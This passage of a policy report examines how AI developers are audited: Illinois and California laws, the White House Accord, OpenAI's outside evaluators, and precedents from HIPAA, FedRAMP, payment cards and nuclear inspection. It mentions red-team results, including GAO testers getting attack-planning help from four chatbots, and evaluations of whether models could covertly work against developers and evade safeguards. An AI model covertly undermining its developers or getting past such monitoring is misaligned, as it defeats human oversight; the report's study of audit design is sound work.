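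Testers' access carries a similar risk. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) proposes an Access–Risk Matrix to show what different levels of access expose. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, there is no agreed vocabulary for this access, and attackers can use even low-level access for reconnaissance. With a common scale, the sample record could give the testers' access as a single grade, which an official could compare across results.

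The sample record includes a test result, but it too can show that a control exists without showing that it works. No attack in Set A succeeded against version 3.3, but the testers then broke that version by hand, so Set A had already missed a real weakness. The record also doesn't include a run with the filter switched off. An official should ask for one using the same 3,000 attacks, because if none succeeds without the filter either, the clean result is no evidence that the filter does anything.

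## Who audits AI developers and with what powers

An official who reads the benefits assistant's compliance record can't tell whether the provider left out test runs that went badly. An auditor with access to the provider's logs could look for them. In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers, though only of those that train the largest models. California passed two laws on who may audit AI, and a group of experts then proposed going much further. Six technology companies also promised to use outside auditors when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump.

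| | Illinois law | California law | California proposal | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets audited | Largest developers, every year from 2028 | Only companies that choose to | Major developers, continuously | The signatories, voluntarily |
| Standard | The law's duties and the developer's own framework | The state law that the audit concerns | Baseline set by the state | Controls work as intended |
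| Auditor | Competent outsider | Registered auditor | Licensed verifier, perhaps chosen by the state | Outsider, no qualifications set |
| Access | Materials "reasonably necessary" | By agreement | "Sufficient" access to models | Not specified |
| Who pays | Developer | Developer | Developer, plus a surcharge for public computing | Not specified |
| Who sees the report | Public and state see a redacted version | Auditor keeps it for ten years | State sees unredacted findings | Committee of the company's board |
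| After a failure | Fine, if the state sues | Report lists repairs | State could order an emergency shutdown | Board committee sees to repairs |

None of these arrangements would require an audit of the benefits assistant. At most, the agency could learn something about the developer of the model it rents.

### Illinois and the developer's own rules

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It requires audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the European threshold, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks. A framework is the developer's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and must cover how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. A risk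 counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

The developer writes the framework, so it largely sets the standard for its own audit. For example, a developer might promise in its framework that outside experts will attack the model's filter before every release. If the experts defeat the filter in seven hours and the developer releases the model anyway, it has kept its promise and may pass the audit. If it had promised to delay any release if the experts defeated the filter in under 40 hours, the same release would be a violation. A developer that wants easy audits therefore has a reason to keep numbers out of its framework. It can also remove them later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

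The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act, but the company may restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The access clause covers "materials" and doesn't mention attacking the model or interviewing staff, so the auditor may need the company's agreement to do either.

The state sees less than the auditor does because the company sends it a redacted copy of the report. The company may remove whatever it must to protect trade secrets or its own cybersecurity. That could easily include a finding that an intruder could copy the model weights, which is the finding a security regulator most needs. The company has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, so officials can at least ask about it.

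A bad audit report has no automatic consequence for the developer. The penalty clause in the Senate's version of the bill, Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, covers developers that skip the audit or break their own framework. Under the enacted law, only the attorney general can enforce the penalties, which are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, while the European AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent.

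### California regulates the auditors first

California nearly made audits compulsory before Illinois did. SB 53, its 2025 law on the most capable models, originally included independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed them in response to opposition, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Under the approach that remained, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes it, companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies have the power to check their claims.

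The two laws of September 2026 prepare for audits without requiring any. From 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling an audit of compliance with state AI law without registering, according to Mondaq (2026). Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit. They also may not negotiate a job with the company while auditing it, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405*. Their reports must include the audit's results and limits.

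SB 813 lets the state designate auditors as independent verification organisations if they have shown they can assess an AI system's risks and choose suitable measures. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any company to hire one. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit that followed the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An earlier draft, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gave developers much stronger protection. A court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, so a certificate would have been worth a lot of money even from a lenient certifier.

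Governor Gavin Newsom brought the deadlines forward nine days after signing the laws, while the summer's break-ins by AI agents were in the news. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and the register of auditors by 1 December 2027. It also orders recommendations by mid-November on four measures: placing verifiers inside developers' offices, having them check the safety reports developers file, requiring a "kill switch" for the most capable models, and widening the definition of a reportable incident.

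California's recommendations go well beyond the Illinois law. The state, rather than each company, would set baseline standards, and outsiders would test models during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Those two changes would remove the main weaknesses of the Illinois audit if the standards are specific enough.

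Besides fining developers, the state could order one to halt a model immediately if officials had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The developer could challenge the order in court but would have to comply in the meantime. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists other proposals, including a power to revoke a verifier's licence and a cut in the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. All the proposals need legislation and cover only catastrophic risk. One of the four experts, Gillian Hadfield, had helped devise the idea of licensed private verifiers, so the group's support for it is not independent. Other states may still follow. Virginia has asked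 a legislative commission to recommend a licensing law, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

### Promises in Washington, evaluators inside OpenAI

The one-page White House Accord of 29 September has four layers, according to National Law Review. Each company runs its own controls, an internal team checks them, an outside auditor assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee makes sure the problems get fixed. The outside audit comes closer to measuring efficacy than the Illinois compliance check does. But the accord sets no tests or auditor qualifications, doesn't require companies to publish the results, and carries no penalty. A company that intended its filter to stop only careless attackers could truthfully report that the filter worked as intended.

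The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would put testing requirements into federal law. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Republican Jay Obernolte supports the bill and that Democrat Ted Lieu called in September for a committee vote. Until such a law passes, federal audits depend on the companies' promises.

OpenAI began to carry out its promise in November by signing agreements with four outside evaluators. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators may get source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models, and can talk to the researchers responsible, depending on what each assessment needs.

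| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of finished models |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training to help OpenAI's researchers debug them |

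This is far more access than the Illinois law guarantees, and Apollo's task tests whether a mitigation actually works. But OpenAI chose the evaluators and agreed on the questions with them. None of the four tasks, as ITPro describes them, covers whether a thief could steal the weights.

Public authorities have their own, more limited access. New York has set up a testing centre at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists and the state's own computing power. It can only study what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. The European Commission can request a developer's security documents or evaluate its model on its own initiative. The reply to such a request can show which protections the developer claims to have. Somebody has to try to break in to find out whether those protections would stop an intruder, and access to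 the model or its source code doesn't allow that.

### What each kind of access can support

| Access | What an auditor can conclude | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public product | Whether these testers could get past its safeguards | What each safeguard adds |
| Versions with and without safeguards | How much a filter reduces successful attacks | Whether anyone responds when it fails |
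| Model internals and training data | Whether there are signs of behaviour that the tests did not trigger | How the company uses the model |
| Documents and logs | Whether the company left out failed tests or ignored alerts | Anything nobody recorded |
| Staff | Whether people follow the written procedures | What they don't know or won't admit |
| Permission to attack the company's network | Whether this team could reach the weights | Whether a hostile state could |

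Queries alone can show that a safeguard is weak. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They used two of the platforms to try to plan an attack with an explosive device, and the other two to try to plan an attack on the electrical grid. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that all four platforms refused some requests or suspended accounts, but the investigators got usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing.

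The investigators needed no cooperation from the companies to establish this. But they ran too few trials to compare the platforms. They also drew partly on outside sources and their own experience, so the result doesn't show how much the platforms added to what an attacker could do without them.

To find the weaknesses behind the break-in at Hugging Face, an auditor would have needed to see the network diagram and the alert log, and to ask the staff why they let the test continue after an alert. Querying OpenAI's public models would not have exposed those weaknesses. Audits limited to one model's behaviour miss organisational failures of this kind.

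An auditor also has to trust that the records are complete. A company can overlook something by mistake, as OpenAI did when it shut down its research model, or it could deliberately leave problems out of the records it prepares for the auditor's annual visit.

A scale of AI Assurance Levels would express such differences as a grade. AAL-1, the lowest, is a time-limited audit of a system. AAL-4, the highest, is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The Illinois audit covers the organisation as well as its systems, but it would probably rank near the lower end because it happens once a year and relies largely on documents the company supplies. Evaluators inside OpenAI can see more, though still only what OpenAI shows them. The grade describes how far to trust the audit, so a developer with terrible security could still have an AAL-4 audit.

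### Private verifiers and the credit-rating problem

Governments are unlikely to hire enough people to do all this, as the two leading institutes' budgets show. In 2023, Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed that governments license private organisations to do the work. Fathom, a non-profit that sponsored SB 813 according to a California State Assembly analysis, promotes a similar plan. The policy analyst Keller Scholl summarises the idea in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* before criticising it. Under the plan, the government sets the outcomes developers must achieve and licenses verifiers. Developers that volunteer for certification get some protection from lawsuits. A verifier that fails to secure the required outcomes can lose its licence.

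There is a good case for having private organisations verify AI models. They can pay testers more than a ministry can, and competition gives them a reason to find better ways of measuring safety. Officials also don't have to write technical rules that go out of date within months. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, thinks verifiers would also keep the facts about a model separate from the political decision about how to act on them. Scholl finds this fanciful, because strong evidence that vaccines are safe has not kept them out of politics.

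Scholl's main objection comes from the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that bundled loans for sale paid credit-rating agencies to grade the bundles. If one agency would not give the top grade, the bank could go to another that would. The agencies had government certification too, but strict ratings lost them customers at once, while the consequences of bad ratings came years later and never threatened their survival. Scholl expects AI verifiers to do the minimum that their licence requires and to compete on speed and cost. Some customers of AI companies might even prefer minimal checks, because the harm from an unsafe model can fall on other people.

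The threat of losing a licence depends on the state noticing bad work, which is hard when the outcome is a rare catastrophe. Suppose a good verifier leaves each of five developers with a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year, and a poor verifier leaves each with a 2 per cent chance. After ten years, the good verifier has a 61 per cent chance of a clean record and the poor one has a 36 per cent chance, so a decade without a catastrophe would hardly distinguish them. The state would have to judge verifiers by their tests instead, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

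Evaluators already describe the pressure that Scholl predicts. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep good relations with the labs, CalMatters reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has heard evaluators say they have to be careful because they want the companies to let them back in. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack relied on about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

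The comparison with credit ratings is limited because audit findings are easier to check. A rating is a forecast that nobody can check for years, but a second tester can repeat an attack on a filter and see whether it works. An auditor who denies a weakness therefore risks someone demonstrating it the next day. Leaving a question out of the audit is much safer for the auditor, and the evaluators' remarks suggest this kind of leniency.

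### Do the proposed remedies work?

A rule that developers must change auditors every few years would stop an auditor from relying on one client forever, but the developer could still choose a lenient successor. Few organisations have the necessary skills, and each new auditor needs time to learn how the company works. Illinois doesn't require rotation, and for now the loss of knowledge would probably outweigh the benefit.

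**Separation from consulting.** An auditor who also advises the developer may end up judging its own advice. Irregular was a partner in Anthropic's misconfigured tests, so if it had audited them, it would have been investigating its own misunderstanding. AB 1405 would forbid such an audit. The Illinois law bars any "financial interest" between auditor and developer but leaves unclear whether a consulting contract counts. Goodfire's work at OpenAI helps researchers debug a model, but it would make Goodfire a poor choice to audit the same model.

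Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic also supports, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The federation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a body that would both fund and accredit evaluators. A common fund means the developer no longer pays its evaluator directly, but if the developer can still choose the evaluator, it can choose a lenient one. The fund works only if someone else makes the choice, as the California experts suggest the state might. Evaluators also need a legal right of access, or the developer can punish a harsh report by withdrawing access.

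Scholl objects that random assignment would remove the competition that should drive verifiers to improve. That is true if every verifier gets the same share of the work regardless of quality. But a regulator could plant weaknesses in a test model and give more work to the verifiers that find more of them. Verifiers would then compete on finding faults rather than on pleasing developers.

As another safeguard, more than 200 researchers and evaluators have asked that several groups be allowed to examine the same company with as much access as its own safety staff. If two independent auditors each have a 50% chance of finding a fault, the chance that both miss it is 25%. A second audit also makes it riskier for the first auditor to stay silent about a fault.

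Governments can spot-check auditors by repeating part of an audit and comparing the results. Suppose an auditor would lose a $1 million contract by reporting a fault, and a licence worth $10 million if the state caught it hiding one. The auditor gains financially by hiding the fault unless the chance of getting caught is above 10 per cent. If a repeat audit finds a hidden fault half the time, the state has to repeat more than a fifth of audits. That means three repeats a year if only ten developers are large enough to need a yearly audit, but it would be impractical with 10,000 systems.

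The penalty has to be large for this to work. Scholl mentions that the accountants of FTX, a collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of just $745,000. With a penalty of that size and no threat to its licence, the auditor in the example would profit from staying silent even if the state caught it every time.

State assignment of auditors and spot checks do the most to address Scholl's objection, and each makes the other more effective. No American law yet requires either for AI audits.

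### Checking results or checking procedures

Suppose a developer has a filter against requests for help with biological weapons, has tested it as its framework promises, and knows that an expert can defeat it in seven hours. The Illinois auditor would confirm that the filter and the test exist and that the developer followed its procedure. The seven hours would affect the audit's result only if the framework set a limit on how quickly the filter could be defeated. A voluntary audit in California could have the same result, because SB 813 defines an audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier draft of the bill would have added a second set of standards, for systems that go substantially beyond the legal minimum, but the final law doesn't contain them.

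Under the White House Accord, an auditor who took the task seriously would attack the filter and report the seven hours to the board committee, but people outside the company might never hear of it. Apollo's and METR's work at OpenAI also checks whether safeguards and monitoring function, but their agreements cover only the subjects OpenAI accepted. The GAO measured results in its tests without asking anyone's permission, and the Commission could do the same in Europe under its power to evaluate a model.

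California's proposal is the only one of the American schemes that could combine a required result, an outside test, and a regulator who sees the finding and can act on it. It could still end up checking only procedures if the state's baseline standards require only that developers test their safeguards. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are assessed only because the law requires it, so audits against a vague standard would probably be vague too.

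Even a good audit under these schemes would be of limited use to the benefits agency. The Illinois reports and the California proposal concern catastrophic risk, so a model that obeys instructions hidden in a claimant's letter could still pass. To learn how the model handles such attacks, the agency would have to ask for test results in its contract with the provider, which would have to get them from the developer or run the attacks itself.

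## How security compliance has worked in other industries

Hospitals, cloud providers, defence contractors, shops and nuclear plants have had to show outsiders that they are secure, some of them for decades. Together they have used most of the arrangements governments are now considering for AI developers. Several worked badly, usually because nobody did the checks or because the checks missed the weaknesses attackers use.

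### RAND's comparison

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), written for the think tank RAND, compares American security regimes that differ in who runs them, what they protect and whether companies have to take part. It lists eight regimes, although its text gives the number as seven. Three cover chemical plants, the electricity grid and classified information, and the other five are in the table.

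| Regime | What it protects | Who checks | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Patients' health information | Government, mostly after complaints and breaches | Repair plan or penalty |
| FedRAMP | Government data in the cloud | Accredited assessor, then government | Loss of approval |
| Defence contracting rules | Sensitive unclassified information | The contractor itself, increasingly an outside assessor | Loss of contracts |
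| PCI DSS | Payment-card data | Outside assessor, scanning company or the merchant itself | Penalties under card contracts |
| Nuclear regulation | Power plants | Government inspectors | Fine or loss of licence |

Every regime had four elements: a body with the authority and staff to run it, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it. Where one of these was weak, fewer organisations complied.

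Mitch and colleagues could not tell which regime produces the best security, because there is little public data on the security performance of the organisations covered. They can show what makes organisations follow rules, but not whether following the rules makes them harder to attack. A regulator that wants a better answer for AI would have to start collecting incident and test data before its rules take effect, as a baseline for later results.

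### Health records

HIPAA, a 1996 law, covers more than a million American health-care providers, insurers and related businesses. The Office for Civil Rights, part of the Department of Health and Human Services, enforces the law's security rules. The department's inspector general examined the office's audits in *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024).

The office audited 207 organisations in 2016 and 2017 by reading documents they sent in, then stopped auditing for seven years. Even if it had kept up that pace, the average organisation would have waited nearly 10,000 years for an audit.

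Each audit covered at most eight of the 180 items in the office's audit protocol. Only two of the eight concerned security, and both were administrative requirements for the organisation to analyse and manage its risks. The auditors did not check any of the physical or technical safeguards that keep intruders out, so a hospital with a thorough risk analysis and badly protected computers could have passed.

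The auditors found serious problems at more than 70 organisations, but the office opened follow-up reviews in only three cases and did not require the other organisations to fix anything. The office said that the audits were voluntary and meant to give technical assistance, and that an organisation could choose to pay a penalty rather than correct its faults. The HHS Office of Inspector General rejected the last point, because an organisation that pays a penalty still has to obey the rules.

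The office blames a lack of money. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of investigators fell from 130 to 91 while annual complaints rose from 11,426 to 46,401, or from 88 per investigator to 510. Mitch and colleagues cite the inspector general's report for the fall in staff, but the figures come from the office's reply, printed at the back of the report, in which it argued for a bigger budget. The complaints also include civil-rights cases, so they overstate the growth in health-data work.

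Though shallow, the audits showed that many of the organisations had made "negligible efforts to comply". According to Mitch and colleagues, the office had relied mainly on self-assessments in HIPAA's early years, and discovered how widespread non-compliance was only when it began auditing a sample. A regulator can learn about the state of an industry by auditing a small sample, even if those audits protect hardly anyone directly.

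A third round of HIPAA audits began in December 2024 and covers the rules most relevant to hacking (The HIPAA Journal). The Office for Civil Rights, which runs the audits, then lost staff in New York and California, who had done much of the HIPAA work (Report on Patient Privacy, 2025). A proposed rule would require an annual compliance audit (Sidley, *Risk Analysis in the Crosshairs*, 2026), but more than 100 hospital systems and industry groups asked the government to withdraw it, citing its cost (TechTarget, *OCR director defends HIPAA updates*). The government has since moved the target date for the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes*, 2026).

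Investigations after a breach are also slow. In October 2021 a ransomware attack on Star Group's health plan affected 9,316 people. The April 2026 settlement required a payment of $245,000 and a two-year repair plan, according to The National Law Review's *HHS Restructuring and New Enforcement Signal Increased Focus on Privacy, Security* (2026). If an investigation of the benefits agency's assistant took four and a half years, the provider would probably replace the model several times during the investigation.

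### Cloud services

FedRAMP approves cloud services for use by American federal agencies. A provider describes its security measures in a plan, an accredited assessor tests those measures, and the government decides whether to approve the service. Requirements are stricter for services that hold more sensitive data. After approval, the provider has to keep scanning its systems for weaknesses and fixing any it finds.

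GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) reports that agencies increased their authorisations by about 60 per cent between 2019 and 2023, but that some also used services FedRAMP had not authorised. Mitch and colleagues attribute some of these workarounds to delays in approval. Slow replies from the parties involved and incomplete paperwork from some providers contributed to the delays, according to ExecutiveGov (2024). A slow approval process can therefore leave an agency less secure if its staff tire of waiting and buy a service that nobody has checked.

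It is hard to tell whether FedRAMP is worth its cost. Estimates of the cost of an approval vary widely, and GAO found the actual costs unclear. In an earlier GAO survey, almost half of 24 agencies reported that FedRAMP had improved the security of their data. This is weak evidence, because the agencies were giving their opinions and more than half did not report an improvement.

The White House budget office proposed an overhaul of FedRAMP in October 2023, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Pushes OMB, GSA to Finalize FedRAMP Work*, and issued the final guidance in July 2024. The guidance is meant to move providers and agencies towards machine-readable records in formats such as OSCAL. In March 2025 the programme started a redesign, FedRAMP 20x, that replaces much of the written description with automated checks of a service's settings. Automated checks work well for questions with a definite answer,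 such as whether staff need a second factor to log in. They could check whether the benefits assistant's database account can open every file, but not how well the assistant resists a letter written to manipulate it.

### Defence contractors

For years, American defence contractors assessed their own compliance with the rules for protecting sensitive unclassified information. In 2019, the Defense Department's inspector general audited a sample of these contractors and found that some lacked multifactor authentication, handled known vulnerabilities badly or protected the information poorly.

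Self-assessments can be far from accurate. Contractors score themselves on a scale from −203 to 110, and in January 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, gave itself 104. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it that the correct score was −142, but the company did not correct its entry until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it. Until then, an official who looked up the score would have seen a nearly perfect one. MORSECORP paid $4.6 million to settle the case in 2025, according to the Justice Department.

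The US Department of Defense verifies contractors' security through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. Contractors with the least sensitive information still assess themselves, many others need a certificate from an outside assessor every three years, and government staff assess a small group with the most sensitive work. The department began writing these requirements into contracts in November 2025 and scheduled wider use of outside certification for November 2026, so it is too early to know whether the certificates reduce information theft.

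The department estimated that an outside assessment would cost a small company a little over $100,000 every three years, not counting the security measures. Mitch and colleagues report that many small firms, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, see the defence rules as a serious barrier to government work. A similar certificate for AI would be a minor expense for OpenAI, but it could cost the benefits agency's provider more than it earns from the assistant.

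### Payment cards

The card industry wrote its own security standard, PCI DSS, and enforces it through contracts. Large merchants hire an outside assessor every year, and smaller ones usually fill in a questionnaire. Many merchants also need an approved company to scan their systems regularly over the internet for known weaknesses. Merchants choose and pay their assessors, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before 2008.

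Security assessors certified the American retailer Target in September 2013, and within about three months attackers had stolen the details of some 40 million payment cards. The theft doesn't prove the assessors did a bad job, because a company can change its systems the day after an assessment, and even a good assessor can miss a weakness.

Better evidence comes from a 2020 experiment that Mitch and colleagues cite. Three computer scientists, Sazzadur Rahaman, Gang Wang and Danfeng Yao, built a fake online shop with 35 known vulnerabilities and submitted it to six commercial scanners. None of the scanners fully followed the industry's scanning rules, and the shop could get certified with major vulnerabilities. The researchers then ran their own limited checks on 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86 per cent had at least one fault that should have disqualified them.

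An AI regulator that planted weaknesses to compare auditors would be running the same kind of experiment. The scanners' task was easier than an AI auditor's would be, since they only had to detect known faults.

### Nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two per site. They have an office at the plant and the same access as regular employees, so they can look at equipment or attend a meeting without arranging a visit. Operators fund the NRC through fees but cannot choose their inspectors. The NRC moves inspectors to another plant after a few years so they don't get too close to the staff.

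Mitch and colleagues add that operators must report performance figures and events that could compromise security, and that the NRC inspects plants with recurring or serious problems more often. The NRC can also suspend a licence, so it has far more power over an operator than the health department has over a hospital.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests whether a nuclear plant's security works, as well as checking its procedures. At least once every three years, a team of mock attackers tries to get into each plant and reach equipment whose destruction could release radiation. The NRC defines the attackers' numbers, weapons and skills in advance, so operators cannot choose an easy threat to defend against. NRC rules do not require operators to defend against an attack by a foreign government, which they may leave to the armed forces. AI developers cannot rely on soldiers in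 the same way to stop a foreign intelligence service from copying a model over the internet.

On-site inspectors can miss a serious fault. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The corrosion had gone on for years while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had inspectors at the plant.

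A regulator could afford to place resident inspectors at the largest AI developers. Two inspectors at each of ten companies would require 20 people, plus specialists to support them. Inspectors at OpenAI could have read its alerts before the break-in at Hugging Face and asked why the test was still running. Assigning two inspectors to each of 10,000 high-risk systems would require 20,000 inspectors.

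### Laboratory tests for each product

The closest precedent for testing every AI product is the certification of cryptographic modules, the software or hardware components that encrypt data. American federal agencies must use certified modules when they protect sensitive information with cryptography. The maker hires an accredited laboratory to test the module and send its report to a programme run by NIST and its Canadian counterpart. Officials review the report and issue a certificate.

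Much of this testing is simpler than testing AI, because a laboratory can give an encryption algorithm a known input and compare the output with the only correct answer. Still, in recent years makers have often waited more than a year for their certificates, mostly because officials could not review the laboratories' reports fast enough. NIST introduced shorter-lived interim certificates in 2024 to reduce the backlog and has been working on automation.

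The certificate covers one version of the module. If the maker repairs a flaw inside the module, the new version needs approval, though the laboratory may have to test only the changes. Until then, an agency has to choose between the certified version with the known flaw and the repaired version without a certificate.

Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as operating systems and smart cards, has trouble keeping up with software updates. The maker states which threats the product resists and under what conditions, and a licensed laboratory checks those claims. An evaluation typically takes many months, and demanding ones can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Microsoft's Windows 2000 got its certificate in October 2002, more than two and a half years after it went on sale. The certificate covered the system with its third service pack and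 one additional fix, so a customer who installed the next security patch no longer had the certified product.

The Windows evaluation also assumed a well-managed, non-hostile group of users. That assumption might have suited an office, but it had little bearing on attackers on the internet. An AI provider that wrote its own threat model could get an equally impressive certificate by assuming that nobody will send its assistant a malicious message.

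Laboratories can miss serious flaws too. In 2017 researchers found that chips from the German manufacturer Infineon generated weak encryption keys, and an attacker could work out some of the secret keys from the public ones. Chips with the flaw had held certificates under both schemes since at least 2012. Estonia had issued about 750,000 identity cards that used the flawed chips.

### What carries over to AI

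Certifying each version would be of little use for a product that changes every month. If certification took a year, the laboratory would finish certifying version 1 around when the developer released version 13. Testing only the changes helps less with AI models than with cryptographic products, because further training adjusts numbers throughout a model and can alter its behaviour unintentionally.

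The benefits assistant is easier to certify in parts than its model. If the provider changes the model but not the database account, a test showing that the account can open only one claimant's files is still valid. The provider would have to repeat the tests with planted letters, because their results depend on the model. A certifier could therefore give the parts of a system different expiry dates, with the latest for restrictions that ordinary software enforces.

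The developer's own security is the easiest part of AI security to certify with existing methods. The buildings, logins, staff checks and networks that protect a model's weights usually change more slowly than the model, and assessors already check similar protections at defence contractors and cloud companies. FedRAMP, for example, approves cloud services that keep changing, then requires continued monitoring and a new assessment after major changes.

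Tests of whether AI systems resist manipulation are not settled enough to write into rules, and a regulator that requires one specific attack test may find it hard to replace later. Mitch and colleagues report that in the chemical industry, the responsible department did not review or update its cybersecurity guidance for more than ten years, and some plants found that the guidance no longer applied to them. The department's chemical security programme lost its legal authority in 2023, when Congress let the law expire.

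Flexible rules also have drawbacks. Chemical plants had to meet 18 security objectives but could propose how, which let a university protect one building instead of fencing in its campus. Under such rules, an official has to judge whether each plan is good enough. Smaller health-care providers also struggled to write the risk assessments that HIPAA requires, because they had no experts. A benefits agency would probably have the same problem, so a regulator would do better to give it a ready-made threat model and test.

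### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues use these precedents to develop four options for securing advanced AI in the United States. They rate each option on security, likely compliance and burden on industry.

| Option | Security | Compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards for high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
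| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgement, since they had no data on which regimes give the best security. The ratings are also not entirely consistent, because the researchers describe the burden of industry certification as moderate in another table.

Under government standards, Congress would turn the American AI testing centre into a regulator. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to show that they can withstand attacks by foreign states, undergo regular audits, and let government teams try to break into their systems. Developers of smaller general-purpose models would have lighter duties, the lightest being registration and self-certification. A developer that failed an audit would get a deadline for repairs, for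 example 30 days for critical faults, and would face fines, a halt to training or public exposure if it missed the deadline.

In the illustration, fines for the worst violations start at $10 million and rise daily, but the researchers suggest capping the total at a percentage of annual revenue, such as 2 per cent. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million would reach a 2 per cent cap with the initial $10 million fine, so the daily increases would add nothing. The power to halt training would matter more, as the power to suspend a licence does for nuclear operators.

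Legislation is the option that covers the most developers and can set the strictest requirements. It also costs industry the most and could slow development or favour large companies. The government might lack the expertise to keep the rules current, and companies that had little say in them might do only the minimum. HIPAA's history suggests that Congress might also pass the law but never fund enough inspectors.

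FedRAMP would add a branch for AI developers. An accredited assessor would test the developer's security, and the government would approve its models for low-, moderate- or high-impact federal uses. An approval might last two years, with a reassessment after major model changes. This needs no new law, so it could start sooner than a scheme that does, but developers that don't sell to the government could ignore it. If the requirements were too strict, some developers might give up federal work, and agencies would lose access to their models.

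A public buyer such as the benefits agency would gain most from this kind of scheme, because it could choose its model from an approved list. The approval would not cover the agency's own filter, scanner or database. The scheme could also have the same delays as FedRAMP, and developers now replace models far more often than every two years.

Under industry certification, developers would form a consortium that sets standards, accredits auditors and publishes a register of certified models. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept the consortium's decisions. Because developers know their own systems, they might find cheaper and more effective protections than a ministry would, and they could update the standards faster. But they would also have a commercial reason to keep the standards low.

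Mitch and colleagues argue that industry regimes still depend on government powers for enforcement. The electricity grid supports this, since voluntary standards were not enough and Congress made them enforceable in 2005, after the 2003 blackout. Payment card standards depend less on government because few shops can afford to lose the right to accept cards. An AI consortium would have no comparable threat unless large customers or the companies that rent out computing power, some of which develop AI themselves, refused to deal with uncertified developers.

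Under self-regulation with government help, developers would set their own rules, while the government would share intelligence about attackers, help write standards, and offer break-in tests and staff vetting. Developers could use some of this help immediately, and a government break-in test could reveal weaknesses that a commercial team would miss. But a developer with poor security could decline the test or ignore the result.

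The four options can be combined. A government could offer break-in tests now, make security approval a condition of its own contracts next, and use what it learns to write binding rules for the largest developers. None of the options is designed for ordinary high-risk systems. The nearest precedent for those is the health-care audits, which a regulator could improve on by testing technical protections in a random sample every year and making providers fix the problems it finds.
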